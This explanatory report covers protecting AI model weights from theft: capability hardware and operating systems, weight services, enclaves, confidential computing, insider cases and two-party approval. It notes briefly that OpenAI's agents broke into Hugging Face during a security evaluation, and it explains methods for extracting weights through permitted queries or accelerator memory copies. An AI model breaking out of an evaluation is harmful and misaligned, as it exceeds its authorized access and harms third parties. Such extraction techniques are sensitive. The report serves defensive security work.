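CHERI builds capabilities into the processor. Programs written in C and similar languages find data in memory through pointers, which are normally plain numbers. A faulty program can follow a pointer past the end of the data it is meant to reach, and attackers exploit these memory-safety flaws to take over programs. CHERI replaces each pointer with a capability that also records which stretch of memory it covers and what the program may do there. The processor blocks any use outside those limits. It prevents programs from forging capabilities with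 a hidden tag bit, much like the hardware that Saltzer and Schroeder sketched in 1975.

Microsoft's security researchers reviewed the memory-safety flaws reported to the company in 2019 and concluded in 2020 that CHERI, combined with other protections, would have reliably stopped at least two thirds of them. A substantial part of that total depended on the other protections, and the researchers assessed reports rather than attacking finished products. CHERI also doesn't help when a program has too much access by design, as with the build system that ran any engineer's script.

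On Arm's prototype chip, Morello, full use of CHERI slowed a standard set of programs by about 15% on average. Its designers attributed most of this to shortcuts in the prototype and expected a slowdown of 2–3% on a more mature chip. In a trial with about 6 million lines of desktop software, developers had to change only about 0.026% of the lines, or some 1,600.

Gutstein (2022), in *Memory safety with CHERI capabilities*, still called CHERI a "promising research" architecture. Companies have since developed commercial processors with it, including SCI Semiconductor's microcontrollers, small chips for devices such as industrial equipment. Esswood's *CheriOS* may interest a laboratory more, because it uses CHERI to build an operating system that its own programs don't have to trust. A laboratory would want similar protection for its weights, since administrators of an ordinary system can usually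 read whatever its programs read. But CHERI protects memory that the main processor manages, so it wouldn't automatically protect a copy of the weights in an accelerator's own memory.

### How many real flaws would this stop?

Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, tried to measure the benefit of small kernels by working out what each of 115 critical Linux flaws would have allowed on a microkernel-based system. They judged that the design alone would have eliminated 29% of the flaws, and that a formally verified microkernel such as seL4 would have eliminated 40%. Only about 4% would have remained critical. In most of the other cases, an attacker would have taken over one component, such as a driver, without controlling the whole machine.

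The study was done on paper, without building the alternative system or running attacks against it, and the result depends on how designers would have divided that system into components. A real one would also have new flaws, which can't be counted by studying flaws in Linux. Heiser leads the group behind seL4, so he isn't a neutral judge. The margin is wide enough that the general finding probably holds even if some of the scoring was generous. However, the study is mainly evidence for dividing up the operating system. Capabilities are a good way to control access between the parts, but the study didn't compare them with any other method.

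None of this research compared access lists and capabilities directly by building the same system both ways and having the same people attack it. The case for capabilities rests on proofs about what they can enforce and measurements showing that their overhead is tolerable.

### Can capabilities leak between secrecy levels?

In 1984 Earl Boebert argued that a pure capability system couldn't enforce the basic military rule that a program handling secret information must not write to anything less secret. The argument was very influential, and two areas in the laboratory can illustrate it. Programs in the general research area may read and write files there, but programs in the weights area may only read them.

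An accomplice in the research area has a capability to write to a file there. He stores a copy of that capability in the file. The compression program in the weights area reads the file and finds the capability. It can now write the weights into the research area, and the rules allowed every step.

Miller and colleagues agree that the attack works on the system Boebert described, but reply that it requires programs that can send capabilities wherever they can send data. Most capability systems don't allow this. In KeyKOS or EROS, the laboratory could let the compression program read data from the research area but not receive capabilities from it, and the accomplice's trick would fail. They cite Shapiro and Weber's proof that any system that controls the two kinds of transfer separately can enforce the rule.

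They also concede that the objection holds where a capability is just a string of bits, as in what they call password capability systems, unless designers add further protection. Anyone who can send text can send such a capability. This brief concession may be the most important part of their paper for a modern laboratory, because network access keys and tokens are strings of bits.

Peter Gutmann (2015), a security researcher at the University of Auckland, was unimpressed by the paper's whole argument. He compared it to an imaginary "Monorail Myths Demolished", in which an advocate picks convenient examples and offers theoretical solutions that don't have to work in practice. This criticism seems unfair on confinement, because KeyKOS had already been providing it to paying customers. It is stronger on revoking access and finding out who has it.

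### Revocation and auditing

The standard way to revoke a capability is to route it through a forwarder, an intermediary that the laboratory can switch off. This needn't be slow, since KeyKOS and EROS both store the result of going through the forwarder so that most uses can skip it. But Rajunas and colleagues point out that if two programs can exchange capabilities through a connection, cutting the connection doesn't revoke the ones they have already exchanged.

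For example, suppose the laboratory lets a partner's program use an evaluation service through a forwarder, and the service answers one request with a capability to read a results folder. When the laboratory switches off the forwarder, the program can no longer use the service, but it can still read the folder. The laboratory can prevent this only by forbidding such exchanges or by putting a forwarder in front of every capability that passes through, and it must plan for this before the partner starts work.

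Capability systems are harder to defend on auditing, because they don't keep a list of who can reach the weight file. Miller and colleagues don't discuss how an auditor would make one. The KeyKOS developers planned a database that would record every connection and how it changed over time. In 1986, when KeyKOS had been in commercial use for three years, they had only a prototype and hadn't yet written the administrator's program that would use it.

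On a single KeyKOS machine, an auditor could in principle find every key to an object by searching all the nodes, because keys exist only there. Tokens on a network can be anywhere, including in a script, a log or an old email. An access list is clearly better for this kind of audit, but it can leave out people who have access in practice. The list on the laboratory's weight file correctly named 10 people at a time when 50 could copy the file.

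### From one machine to a cluster

KeyKOS, EROS and seL4 can make strong guarantees because one kernel controls every transfer of a capability. A laboratory has many machines, and no single kernel controls what passes between them. Miller and Shapiro acknowledge that capabilities between machines, which depend on cryptography, have "somewhat weaker properties" than those inside one. Shapiro and colleagues ended their 1999 presentation of EROS with a list of open questions, the first of which was how to distribute a capability system securely and efficiently.

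Miller and colleagues explain that SPKI, a system of signed certificates that grant access, can't confine access because anyone who has a certificate can give a copy to anyone else. A forwarder could in principle still make access revocable, but they had not heard of anyone building one with SPKI and weren't sure it would be practical. The laboratory can't cite EROS to answer an objection to its partner tokens, because the tokens lack the property that made EROS's proof possible.

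The results carry over to a single machine that handles weights. The laboratory can start the compression program with one file to read, one to write and no network, and the evidence from Capsicum suggests that this takes modest effort. The laboratory can also apply the idea behind the KeyKOS factory to a group of machines. Before a job starts, an automatic check can list every credential, storage location and network route the job will have, and refuse to start it if any of them leads outside. This engineering control would have no proof behind it, but the laboratory would not have to judge whether the vendor's code is honest.

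The speed measurements are weak evidence about a cluster, where moving data between machines may matter far more than the time to open a file. The seL4 proofs don't cover accelerators or their drivers. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* observes that in military systems, a malicious user with high clearance doesn't need a covert channel to give secrets away, and any of the 13 could likewise copy the weights without one.

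Most real systems combine access lists and capabilities, as UNIX has for decades. When a program opens a file, UNIX checks the permissions of the user's account. The program then uses a descriptor that works much like a capability. The combination suits a laboratory, whose 612 staff and partners change far less often than its running programs.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI agents. Existing authorization systems would determine each known identity's basic access, and every agent further down a chain of delegation would get a narrower set of capabilities. In a trial implementation, each decision took less than 10 microseconds. Tallam argues for the design's security properties but doesn't formally prove them, and hasn't yet tested the full system with working agents.

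For the compression job, the cloud's IAM system would check that the employee is one of the 13, and the launcher would then pass the program its two files. An auditor could read the access list to see who can start the job, and the launcher's code to see what the job can reach. The launcher needs standing access to the weights, as Tymshare's compiler had to its directory. It should therefore be short enough to check line by line, and it shouldn't accept file names from its users. The compressed file is itself a working copy of the model, so the laboratory still has to decide who can open it.

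## Letting work use the weights without anyone holding a copy

Like compression, fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a task) leaves behind a new copy of the model. A researcher who studies the model's internals on an ordinary cluster also starts by loading the weights onto a machine she controls. If the laboratory works like this, the list of people who can copy the model will grow again each time someone shortens it.

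The alternative is to let only one service read the weights. People can use the model through that service without getting a copy of the file.

### The weight service

The service offers four uses of the model, and each one needs its own capability.

| Capability | What the holder sends | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Query | A prompt | The model's answer |
| Fine-tune | Training examples and settings | A query capability for the adapted model |
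| Inspect | Prompts and a choice of approved measurements | The results |
| Export | The name of an approved destination | A confirmation, while an encrypted copy goes to the destination |

Only the export capability lets someone move the weights, and people rarely need it. The engineer who moves the model to new machines once a year would get an export capability for that day. The vendor's compression program would run inside the service. Its output would stay there as a second model with its own query capability, so nobody would have to open the compressed file.

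The laboratory can now remove all 13 people's direct access to the weight file. But anyone who can change the service's code can make it write out the weights. If 4 engineers can release a new version of the service, those 4 can still copy the model, and the administrators of the machines it runs on may be able to as well. The people who can copy the model are now those who maintain the service, a smaller group than those who use the model.

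Like the launcher for the compression job, that program could become a confused deputy if it accepted file names. Users instead pass it a capability for the data they want to fine-tune the model on, or for the model they want to query.

### Facet, caretaker and membrane

Programmers who work with capabilities have standard ways to build such a service. This pseudocode shows three of them.

```
model = load(open_weight_file())     # no other program can do this

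make_query_facet(model):
    return an object that accepts
        ask(prompt):   return run(model, prompt)

make_caretaker(target):
    on = true
    forwarder = an object that accepts
        any request:   if on, pass it to target and return the result
                       otherwise refuse
    switch = an object that accepts
        cut_off():     on = false
    return forwarder, switch

make_membrane(target):
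    on = true
    wrap(thing):
        if thing is plain data, return it unchanged
        return an object that accepts
            any request:   if not on, refuse
                           wrap everything the request carries
                           pass the request to thing
                           return wrap(the result)
    switch = an object that accepts
        cut_off():     on = false
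    return wrap(target), switch
```

A facet is an object that offers one narrow use of something more powerful. The query facet accepts only `ask`. It has no request that returns the weights, so the service doesn't need a rule about who may request them.

The caretaker is the forwarder from earlier sections, written out in full. The laboratory gives the forwarder to a partner and keeps the switch that cuts off access. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) traces the pattern to David Redell's 1974 work and discusses why some researchers still concluded that capability systems can't revoke access. Those researchers looked only at permissions. After the cut-off, the partner still has permission to use the forwarder, so its permissions are unchanged even though it can no longer reach the model.

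Audits can miss indirect access in the same way. Miller describes a proposal to give a security officer a list of everyone with permission to reach an object, but notes that it would omit anyone who reaches the object through a caretaker. An auditor who checks who may read the laboratory's weight file will find only the weight service. To find out who can use the model, and how, the auditor has to read the service's code and its record of issued capabilities.

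Revoking a caretaker doesn't cut off capabilities that the object behind it has already given out, such as a partner's capability to query a model the partner has fine-tuned. A membrane wraps every capability that passes through it in either direction, so a single switch can cut them all off. Plain data goes through unwrapped, since nobody can take back an answer that the partner has already read. Miller warns that his short version of the membrane, which the pseudocode follows, isn't efficient enough for practical use.

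There is good evidence that the patterns work, at least on a small scale. Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017) gave machine-checked proofs for the caretaker and the membrane in *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*. They showed that if a program passes only properly wrapped values to untrusted code, that code can't break the rules the program sets for its own private data, whatever it does.

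Their simplest example, a read-only wrapper, is safe only if everything that can be read through it is also safe to share. If an inspect facet returned an object for one of the model's layers, and the holder could read that layer's weights from the object, the facet would leak the model even though it let no one change it.

The proofs cover programs in a small language designed for the purpose. A weight service runs on many machines, and model checking has shown that some capability patterns that are secure within a single program are vulnerable in a distributed system. The laboratory would therefore have to test its own version.

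### One interpretability job

Interpretability is research into what happens inside a model while it produces an answer. Suppose our researcher on the evaluation team wants to know whether the model can distinguish tests from ordinary use. She has 2,000 prompts, half of them from tests. She wants to record the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, as it processes each prompt. She would then use them to train a probe, a small classifier that here guesses whether a prompt came from a test. If the probe guesses well, the activations contain information about the difference.

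1. She writes and debugs her script on a small public model outside the service.
2. The laboratory makes an inspect facet for her job and puts it behind a membrane. It gives her the wrapped facet and keeps the switch.
3. She sends the prompts and asks for a recording of layer 40. The service runs the prompts and stores the activations. She gets a capability for the recording, which the membrane has wrapped.
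4. She sends the correct labels for 1,500 of the prompts and asks the service to train a probe on that part of the recording. She gets a wrapped capability for the probe.
5. She asks how well the probe does on the other 500 prompts. The answer is 460 correct, or 92%. This is plain data, so it passes through the membrane unchanged.
6. On Friday she moves to another project, and the laboratory uses the switch. The facet, the recording and the probe all stop working for her. She keeps the 92%.

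With a caretaker in place of the membrane, she would still have the recording and the probe after step 6.

The service doesn't release the activations, partly because they are so large. Suppose each layer outputs 10,000 numbers for every token, at 2 bytes each. A 500-token prompt going through 100 layers then produces 1 gigabyte of activations, and her 2,000 prompts produce 2 terabytes, twice the size of the weight file. If researchers routinely exported that much data, a stolen copy of the weights would be hard to spot among the exports.

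### Weight enclaves

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes where a service like this could physically run. It is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft would put all work on a laboratory's most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, only isolated sets of machines called weight enclaves would have direct access to the weights.

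Training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability require the weights, so they take place in the enclaves. An enclave runs only programs that the laboratory has tested and cryptographically signed. The draft also forbids interactive coding there, so a researcher can't open a session and type commands.

Experiments that AI models write and run stay outside the enclaves, on confined machines with few privileges. They involve a lot of code that no person has fully reviewed, and an enclave that accepted it would have the same weakness as the build system that ran any engineer's script. Less sensitive models also stay outside the enclaves.

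The draft confines each enclave to a single site, allows it no direct network connection to any other enclave, and limits how much data can leave it. Large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may rule out training a model across several sites.

The draft is a specification, so it offers no evidence yet about how well an enclave works in practice. It lists security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI as contributors, but that doesn't mean they endorse it.

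### What OpenAI and Google have described

OpenAI's published controls are closer to guarding a file than to running a weight service. *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described AccessManager, the system OpenAI researchers used to request access to weight storage. More than one person had to approve a request, and access to sensitive resources expired after a set time. GPT-4 suggested narrower roles to people who might otherwise have asked for broad ones. The research network blocked outgoing connections except to listed addresses. The access rules reduced the number of people with access at any moment, but someone with an approved request could still reach the stored weights.

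That account is now two and a half years old. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from 2026, still lists encryption and multi-person approval for unreleased weights. It also lists "interface access" to a model's parameters, which is monitored, rate-limited and restricted to authorised staff. Models run in sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default, according to the framework. These measures would fit a weight service, but the framework doesn't specify whether the interface is the only way to reach the weights or how many people can still read the files.

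Google has applied the same principle to its production systems, the machines that run its public services. According to Google (2024), most of its staff can't log in to those machines and type commands. Teams with predictable tasks get a narrow interface that offers only those tasks, in effect a facet. Teams that can't predict what they will need send commands through a safe proxy, a program that checks each command against a policy before executing it. A few teams that work on the lowest layers can still log in with a second person's approval.

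Google describes one such proxy, the Tool Proxy, which handles a command in four steps. It logs the request, checks that the policy allows this engineer to run this command, waits for a colleague's approval if the command is sensitive, and then executes it and returns the output. The servers refuse direct connections except in emergencies. The approach also has benefits beyond security. Google estimates that its wider programme of removing direct human access could have prevented or reduced the severity of about 13% of the outages it evaluated.

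Google also acknowledges that a proxy has drawbacks. It costs money to run, and work stops if it fails. Mistakes in its policy can let the wrong people through, and it is an attractive target for attackers. Google limits the damage from a takeover by passing on the caller's identity with each request, so that nothing runs under the proxy's own permissions. The weight service can't do this, because its users have no permission to read the weights and the service has to use its own.

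Google's experience is the best evidence that a large engineering organisation can work this way, though the evidence comes from Google itself. Maintaining a production service is also more repetitive than research, so a fixed set of commands covers more of the work than it would in research.

### Releasing the key only to approved machines

The service's computers still have to load the weights, and their administrators could then read them. Confidential computing addresses this by using hardware to hide a program and its data from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. In 2024, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* called for confidential computing on AI accelerators. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*, the weights would stay encrypted until they were loaded, and only authorised chips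 could decrypt them.

The design depends on attestation, a hardware-signed cryptographic proof of what software a machine is running.

1. The laboratory encrypts the weight file and stores the key in a separate key service. The encrypted file can sit in ordinary storage, since it is useless without the key.
2. An accelerator starts up. As it loads each piece of its internal software, it records a fingerprint of it, a short number that changes if the software changes.
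3. The key service sends the accelerator a random number. The accelerator signs this number and its fingerprints with a private key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old answer.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with its list of approved software. If both are right, it sends the weight key in a form that only this accelerator can open.
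5. The accelerator blocks the host computer from the part of memory it is about to use. It then decrypts the weights there and runs the model. It encrypts any data that has to leave before it lets the host see that memory again.

Steps 2 to 5 follow the requirements that Thiergart and colleagues set for accelerators in a weight enclave. Under those requirements, the chip must also keep its keys in a separate secure component that the host can't read, and reject any program without a valid signature.

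Key release also makes it harder to leak the key through a covert channel, because no employee or ordinary program ever holds it. But anyone who can edit the list of approved software can add a program that prints out the weights, and the key service will then send the key to a machine running it. Changes to that list therefore need to be controlled at least as tightly as access to the file once was.

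Attestation proves that the machine is running the software version the laboratory approved, but it can't show that this version is safe or free of bugs.

### What current hardware covers

NVIDIA makes most of the accelerators that AI companies use, and its recent Hopper and Blackwell generations support confidential computing. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes what that protects.

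| Where the weights are | Protection | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| On the link between the host and the accelerator | Encryption | Little, if every machine supports it |
| On links between accelerators in one protected group | Encryption and authentication | Anything outside the group, which is at most one rack |
| On the network between racks | None from this feature | Everything, unless the laboratory adds its own encryption |
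| In the accelerator's memory | Access control | The weights themselves, which are not encrypted there |

Our laboratory can serve the model within the one-rack limit. NVIDIA's largest protected group has 72 accelerators, so each would hold about 14 gigabytes of the 1-terabyte file. Training takes many more machines and would extend beyond the protected group.

Memory is the larger gap. The accelerator reads the weights for every token it produces, and Jain and colleagues say encrypting them in memory would slow this down too much. Citing earlier measurements, they put the delay from current confidential computing at roughly 10–20%, and they say most inference still runs without it.

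Thiergart and colleagues add that a Blackwell accelerator relies on the protected area of the server's main processor to isolate its memory and verify code. For SL5, they say, the accelerator should control both functions itself. They also say that chip vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist.

Physical attacks on this kind of hardware are cheap. In 2025 academic researchers built small devices that sit between a server's main processor and its memory chips, and used them to read data that Intel's and AMD's confidential computing was supposed to hide. Some researchers extracted the keys that sign attestations, using equipment that cost less than about $1,000. A thief with such a key could forge the proof in step 3 and have the weight key sent to an unprotected machine. All these attacks require physical access to the server, so locks and guards still matter,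 especially if the laboratory rents space in another company's data centre.

Jain and colleagues tested two other attacks in 2026 that bypass the software serving the model. In one, another computer with a modified driver copies the accelerator's memory over the link to the host while that link is idle. On accelerators without confidential computing, they rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model from such a copy in about eight hours. They could do this because serving software stores weights in long unbroken stretches, in a predictable order.

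### CloakLM and secure weight modules

Jain and colleagues responded by building CloakLM, which removes that order by loading the model's layers in a random sequence and scattering their contents across memory in 2-megabyte pages. It also fills the idle link with dummy traffic, which raised the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. With CloakLM running, the same method could not rebuild even 64 megabytes of a model in eight hours.

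The performance overhead is low. Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown in answering prompts on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Shuffling the pages takes about 1.5 seconds per accelerator. They report that the dummy traffic lengthens loading by 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, which would add 18 minutes for the laboratory's file. Their individual timings fit that rate only if each parameter takes up one byte. If each takes up two, the delay would be about half as long.

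CloakLM's protection is also limited, as its developers acknowledge. It assumes that the operating system is trustworthy, and anyone who can read its record of where the pages are can put them back in order. The weights in each page remain unencrypted. The test attacker searched for the right order by trial and error, and a better method, perhaps one that uses the numbers in the pages to recognise which belong together, might do much better. The second attack, eavesdropping on the link, was emulated with a small classifier and no physical listening device. CloakLM looks like a sensible extra for a laboratory that rents its accelerators, but it can't replace encryption.

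A secure weight module, a proposed tamper-resistant hardware device that protects the weights inside it from theft or misuse, would go further. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank possible work on AI security. They ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and the secure weight module eighth. Banks already use tamper-resistant devices to guard cryptographic keys, but a key fits in a few dozen bytes. A weight module would have to hold a terabyte and either run the model at a useful speed or send the weights to another chip that can.

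### When permitted requests add up to a copy

Even perfect hardware would not solve the composition problem, in which several requested operations may each be harmless alone but together leak the weights.

Much of a model's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers, *x*, by a table of weights, *W*, to get another list, *y* = *Wx*. Suppose the weight service lets our researcher read *y* and set *x*, as interpretability researchers do to see how a change in activations affects the answer. If she sets the first number in *x* to 1 and the others to 0, then *y* is exactly the first column of *W*. If each list has 10,000 numbers, 10,000 such requests, one per column, give her all 100 million weights in the table.

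The laboratory's model has about 500 billion 16-bit weights, or 5,000 tables of this size. Copying all of it would take 50 million requests, which is manageable for a script. Real models have other steps between the tables, but a researcher who can choose where to write and read can work around many of them.

She doesn't even need to set *x*. If she can read both *x* and *y* for 10,000 sufficiently different inputs, she can solve for *W*. Two colleagues could split this work, one recording the layer's inputs and the other its outputs, and neither recording would contain the weights.

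A membrane doesn't help, because *y* is plain data and passes straight through. The best defence is probably to offer larger operations, as in the job above, where the researcher asked for a trained probe and its score and never saw an activation. The service can also refuse to let one person combine certain requests, but the example of the two colleagues shows that it would have to track requests across people and projects. The last defence is a limit on the total data leaving the enclave, since 50 million lists of 10,000 numbers come to a terabyte.

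Thiergart and colleagues describe the same problem inside the accelerator. Even if every program on it has a valid signature, a compromised host might choose the order in which the programs run. Copying memory and sending finished answers to the host are both normal operations, so the host could have the accelerator copy the weights to where it keeps finished answers, then request them as if they were an answer.

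The draft describes two remedies as promising. The accelerator's internal software could accept only approved sequences of operations, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Or the laboratory could combine many small operations into a few large programs and verify each program as a whole, which leaves the host less to rearrange. The second doesn't require the chip maker's help but may be complicated to implement. Current products do neither, and the draft lists as an open question whether either is feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability. Interpretability looks like the hardest case, because its researchers keep inventing new sequences of operations.

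### What researchers lose

Much of interpretability research consists of changing a line of code, looking at the result and changing another line. The ban on interactive coding prevents this for the restricted model. If testing and signing a program takes an hour, our researcher gets at most eight attempts in a working day instead of perhaps fifty.

She can recover some of this speed by debugging on a small public model first, as she did in her job. That doesn't work for behaviour that only the restricted model shows, which is often the reason for studying that model. A menu of approved measurements helps with common tasks, but someone has to build, check and extend it. Google says its own move away from direct access needs extensive automation and new interfaces. It also concedes that its rule of running only reviewed code can slow the early stages of a new system, and it exempts some experiments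 that involve no sensitive data.

The most direct evidence from an AI laboratory comes from OpenAI's response to a July 2026 incident, in which its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then required stronger isolation for programs that run untrusted code and cut back on permanent privileges, at "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly to harden its research environment. In mid-August, a significant number of other workloads were still waiting to move to the new environment, and OpenAI was giving priority to safety and alignment work.

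OpenAI made those changes to contain AI models, and made them in a hurry while research was already running on the old systems. A laboratory that builds a weight service before its researchers depend on direct access should face less disruption. OpenAI's experience still suggests that such a service would slow research more than it would slow the model's answers.

There will be pressure for exceptions, which OpenAI's 2024 account called vital in some cases, with other controls to compensate. If the permitted operations don't cover a researcher's job, a laboratory aiming for SL3 could allow her a supervised session inside the enclave, on a machine with no outgoing connection. She could type whatever she liked but take away only the results that a colleague had checked. If the laboratory lent her the file for a week instead, it would have no way to recall the copy afterwards.

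## Limiting what one employee can do alone

The four engineers who release the weight service's code can still copy the model. Somebody has to maintain the service, so the laboratory can't reduce that number to zero. But it can require a second person's approval before anyone runs a new version of the code or exports a copy of the model.

Five public cases give some idea of what real insiders do, and so of whether this would stop them. Three involve employees of AI companies, and two are leaks of weights that a developer had shared with outsiders.

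### What insiders have taken

Linwei Ding's case is the best documented because it went to trial. Google hired him in 2019 to write software for the data centres that train its AI models, and gave him access to confidential information about their hardware and software. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, he uploaded that information to a personal cloud account for about a year, starting in May 2022. He copied text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Google's data loss prevention system, which is meant to detect confidential files leaving the company's network, did not detect the uploads.

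Prosecutors' count of the files rose from more than 500 in the first indictment to more than 1,000 in the second. At the trial they said the engineer had moved over 14,000, though the dispute was about 105 documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes more than 2,000 pages about chips, network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The trade secrets it lists don't include model weights.

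Google found out in December 2023, a year and a half after the first upload, when it heard that Ding had presented himself at a Beijing investor conference as the head of a startup. A colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at a Google building to make him appear to be at work.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge upheld the theft counts but threw out the espionage counts, because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He received one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing.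 The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), so it is worrying that Google missed it for so long.

Least privilege might have reduced what Ding took, since a software engineer may not have needed every document on chips and network cards. But his job required some of this material, so least privilege wouldn't have prevented the theft. Requiring a second approver wouldn't have helped, because no company can ask for a colleague's approval each time an engineer opens a design document. Blocking uploads from work laptops to personal accounts would have addressed the theft more directly.

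In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he copied confidential files about its Grok models from his work laptop to his own storage shortly before he left for a job at OpenAI. He worked on those models, so he had legitimate access to at least some of the files. Narrower access would probably have helped only if he could also open files his work didn't require.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes the criminal complaint. Security cameras had shown an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, near the room about six times that month, although he had no authority to enter it. OpenAI put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera filmed him checking behind the television. OpenAI fired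 him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

Alfozan pleaded not guilty in November to one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison (凤凰网, *OpenAI会议室窃听案*, 2026, in Chinese). In a motion for his release, his lawyer said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026). Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't necessarily complete. His trial is due to start on 20 January.

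He had legitimate access to an internal tool that, according to the complaint, he used to look up meeting rooms and calendars. If the allegations are true, OpenAI's rules already limited the room to people who needed access, but he could still get in. Requiring a second person to approve file access does not prevent someone from recording conversations with a microphone.

In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA weights to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted the files on the forum 4chan. Meta intended approved researchers to have full copies, so a second approver at Meta would presumably have allowed the same downloads. Giving researchers only query access would have prevented such a leak, but also much of the research that Meta wanted to encourage. In January 2024 a Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote that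 an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. The customer was entitled to have the file, but if it needed only the model's answers, Mistral could have run the model itself and the employee would have had no file to leak. Requiring a second approver at the customer might also have prevented the leak, but Mistral had no way to enforce that rule on the customer's machines.

These cases are a biased sample. A theft becomes public when someone notices it and the company sues or calls the police, or when the thief publishes the result. Someone who copied weights for a foreign government without being noticed would not publish them, so the known cases probably include too many clumsy thieves and too few skilled ones. These cases also can't show how often insiders steal.

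Documents and conversations are hard to protect with approvals. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out that know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass some of it on. Its main recommendation is to divide know-how into compartments, so that few people ever have all of it. Approvals are more practical for model weights, which are one large object that people seldom need to move, so a second person can approve each move.

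### How two-party authorization works

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a rule of this kind for any employee who needs access to model weights. ASL-3 is the company's name for a set of protections that it first applied to its model Claude Opus 4. In our laboratory, the engineer who moves the model to new machines once a year would go through these steps:

1. She signs in with a physical security key. Someone who has only stolen her password can't make the request.
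2. She gives a justification, such as which machines the model is going to and why.
3. A second person approves or refuses the request when she makes it. It isn't enough that her manager put her on a list in January.
4. She receives an export capability that stops working by itself after a limited time, here at the end of the day.

Automatic expiry is useful because other ways of ending access can fail. Apple alleges that a bug let an engineer who had left for OpenAI keep reaching confidential information on Apple's servers for weeks (Ars Technica, *Apple sues OpenAI after ex-engineer allegedly used bug to steal trade secrets*, 2026). If each of his permissions had lasted only a day, Apple would have had much less access to revoke when he left.

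Anthropic also expects the rule to make monitoring easier, because there are fewer accesses to watch. Among insiders, however, the ASL-3 security standard covers only those who have no access to systems that process weights. Those who have such access, or can request it for a limited time, are best placed to steal the weights, but they count as "sophisticated" insiders and fall outside the standard. Our engineer would be one of them. The rule still makes theft harder for her, because she would have to deceive or recruit a colleague, but Anthropic doesn't present it as sufficient. The report lists exceptions and bypasses among the things the company still had to reduce, and Anthropic promised in its announcement to do further work on sophisticated insiders.

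The draft SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, is stricter. It divides all jobs into five sensitivity levels, the highest of which is for custodians of the weights. At least one custodian must take part in authorizing any operation on the weights. Everyone else needs a custodian as an escort to enter rooms where SL5-protected information is stored or processed, and two authorized people must be present in those rooms at all times.

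The draft allows two ways to enforce joint approval. One is an approval workflow, which is software that waits for both people to agree. The other is to split a cryptographic key so that neither person can use their part alone. Suppose the key is 1011 (a real one might have 256 digits). The laboratory picks a random number, 0110, and gives it to the first custodian. The second gets 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and the random number differ. Comparing the two parts the same way recovers 1011. Each part on its own is equally consistent with every possible key, so it reveals nothing about the real one.

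If either custodian loses her part, the key can't be recovered. More elaborate schemes avoid this by letting, for example, any 2 of 5 custodians rebuild it.

### How much a second person helps

Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of being compromised, whether through bribery, blackmail, a grudge or account takeover. This figure is only an illustration, because nobody has published a reliable one. If *n* people can each act alone and each has a chance *p* of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the 50 people who could originally reach the laboratory's weights, this is 4.9% per year.

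If a theft requires two compromised people, the laboratory can subtract the probability that exactly one is compromised, which is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, or 4.8%. That leaves a probability of about 0.12% that at least two are compromised.

This assumes that an honest approver refuses every bad request. If honest approvers approve 20% of them, a single compromised person succeeds one time in five. The risk is then 4.8% × 0.2 plus the original 0.12%, or about 1.1%.

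| Yearly chance of a successful theft | 50 people | 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| Each person can act alone | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Two compromised people needed | 0.12% | 0.0045% |
| Second person needed, but honest approvers pass 20% of bad requests | 1.1% | 0.2% |

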